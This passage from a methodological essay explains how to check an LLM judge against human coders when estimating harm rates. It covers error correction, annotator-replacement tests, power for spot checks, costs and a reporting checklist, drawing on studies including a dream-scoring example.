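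Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger distortions with real models. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, so the test measured accuracy, not safety. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better. One judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. With a second judge, Gemma was 11.5 points behind before correction and 21.8 points behind after it.

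Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals then ran from about −64 to at least +35 points. With separate labels, *PPI++* gave estimates of about +14 and +15, which were in the right direction but too large. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than choose the method with the most convenient result.

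These judges were barely better than guessing on Gemma's biology answers, with a *J* of 0.09 and 0.18, so a good safety judge should cause smaller errors. But a shared correction can still mislead when two models are close. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' *J* was moderate and didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 and 8.9 points behind, and both intervals excluded zero.

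### Can the judge take a coder's place?

Some evaluators have a different question. They would otherwise hire another coder, and they want to know whether the judge would do as well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding this:

1. At least three coders label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The evaluator sets one coder aside and checks, for each item, how well that coder and the judge each match the remaining coders. Whichever does better gets a point, and a tie gives both a point.
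3. The judge beats that coder if its share of points is significantly higher than the coder's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test treats the coders' collective view as the best available standard, so it can't reveal an error that the coders and the judge share. Its results also vary between parts of a task. In one dataset of skin images, every model that could process the images passed the test for colour features but struggled with shape. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each domain separately.

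The basic version of the test can pass a judge that misses every rare harm. Suppose three coders agree on all of 100 outputs, five of which are unsafe, and a judge labels everything safe. The judge ties with each coder on 95 outputs and loses on five, so its share of points is 0.95 against the coder's 1. The difference of 0.05 is significantly smaller than even the strictest suggested allowance, so the judge passes. Safety evaluators should use the weighted version that Calderon and colleagues offer for imbalanced labels.

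*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer test that handles this case better. It needs at least three human labels for each item, but they don't have to come from the same coders throughout. The evaluator repeatedly draws a panel of labels, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if a significance test shows that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10 percent. In the example above, alpha would drop from 1 to about 0.48, and the judge that labels everything safe would fail.

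About 100 items were often enough for the newer test. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for the judge to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of coders, and suggest testing such groups separately.

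Neither test separates missed harms from false alarms, so someone who plans to publish a harm rate still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

### When can an evaluator reuse an old check?

Schredl advises that dream researchers can cite published reliability figures. This is reasonable for scales that many teams have applied successfully, but Foulkes's imagination scale shows the risk of relying on one team's figures. The risk is greater with an LLM judge, because the judge, its instructions and the material it rates can all change within a month.

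A new judge is the easiest change to deal with. The human labels are still correct, so the evaluator only has to run the new judge on the same answers, as Fiedler points out. The same goes for a new prompt, unless the evaluator wrote it after studying the judge's mistakes on those answers. The evaluator may not notice when a provider updates a model without changing its name, which is a good reason to rerun the judge on the labelled answers before every major test.

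Testing a new model requires new human labels, because the existing labels are for another model's answers. Reusing the judge's sensitivity and specificity means assuming that they are the same for both models, and Fiedler's biology results show how badly that assumption can fail. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* took error rates from labelled pairs that included AI reviews and also applied them to pairs of human reviews, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

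A small spot check on the new model can reveal a large drop in the judge's accuracy, but not the smaller changes that can reverse a close comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 95 to 90 percent, an evaluator needs about 430 safe outputs from each model. A check on 50 outputs that finds no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the judge is equally accurate on both models.

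If the evaluator can't collect new labels, they can at least publish a range for the true harm rate. Suppose the judge's specificity on earlier models was between 90 and 95 percent, and its sensitivity was always about 84 percent. If the judge labels 13.7 percent of a new model's outputs harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 11 percent. That range is too narrow if the new model writes in a way that is new to the judge.

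### Is this too expensive?

An LLM judge still saves labor when humans check it, because they only need to label a sample of the answers. If a coder takes two minutes per answer, two coders can each label 1,000 answers in a combined 67 hours or so, less than one working week per coder. That is a lot of work for a student project but very little for a developer about to release a model to millions of people.

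Dream researchers with far smaller budgets have done such checks. In *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams*, Elce, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) had three language models score 2,038 dream reports and 1,679 reports of waking experiences from 1 to 9 on 16 qualities, such as bizarreness, emotional tone and movement. They used the median of the three models' scores, which gave nearly 60,000 final scores, an enormous job for human coders.

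To check the models' scores, the researchers had four trained raters score a subset of the dreams. Rank correlations between the raters' scores and the models' scores ranged from 0.627 to 0.999, depending on the quality being scored. According to the paper, this was comparable to the raters' agreement with one another. The researchers also compared the models' scores with self-ratings from a separate study, in which other participants kept dream diaries and rated their own dreams. These correlations averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.319 to 0.847.

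The second check is especially valuable because the dreamers knew something that wasn't in the text. One would expect the lower correlations if the reports leave out part of the experience, as they did with emotions in Schredl and Doll's study.

A safety evaluator would need more than these checks, because correlations can't detect scores that are consistently too high. Both checks also used only dreams, although one of the study's main comparisons was between dreams and waking reports. If the models inflated bizarreness scores more for one kind of report than the other, the checks couldn't have detected it. This probably matters little for the largest differences in the study, since dreams scored so much higher on bizarreness that a small bias couldn't explain the gap. But a bias of the same size could change the result of a close comparison between two models.

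### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for evaluations with LLM judges covers the estimate, the correction and the uncertainty. Together with the details that a reader needs about the human labels, it suggests the following list:

- the rubric, and the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- how the evaluator chose outputs for human labelling, with any weights, and how many outputs the judge failed to label
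- who the coders were, what they could see, and how well they agreed before discussing their labels
- the four counts of safe and unsafe labels from judge and coders, separately for each tested model and, where numbers allow, each type of harm
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals
- the harm rate before and after correction, the method of correction, and which sources of uncertainty the margin of error includes
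- for comparisons, whether each model had its own human labels and, if not, the evidence that the judge is equally accurate on both
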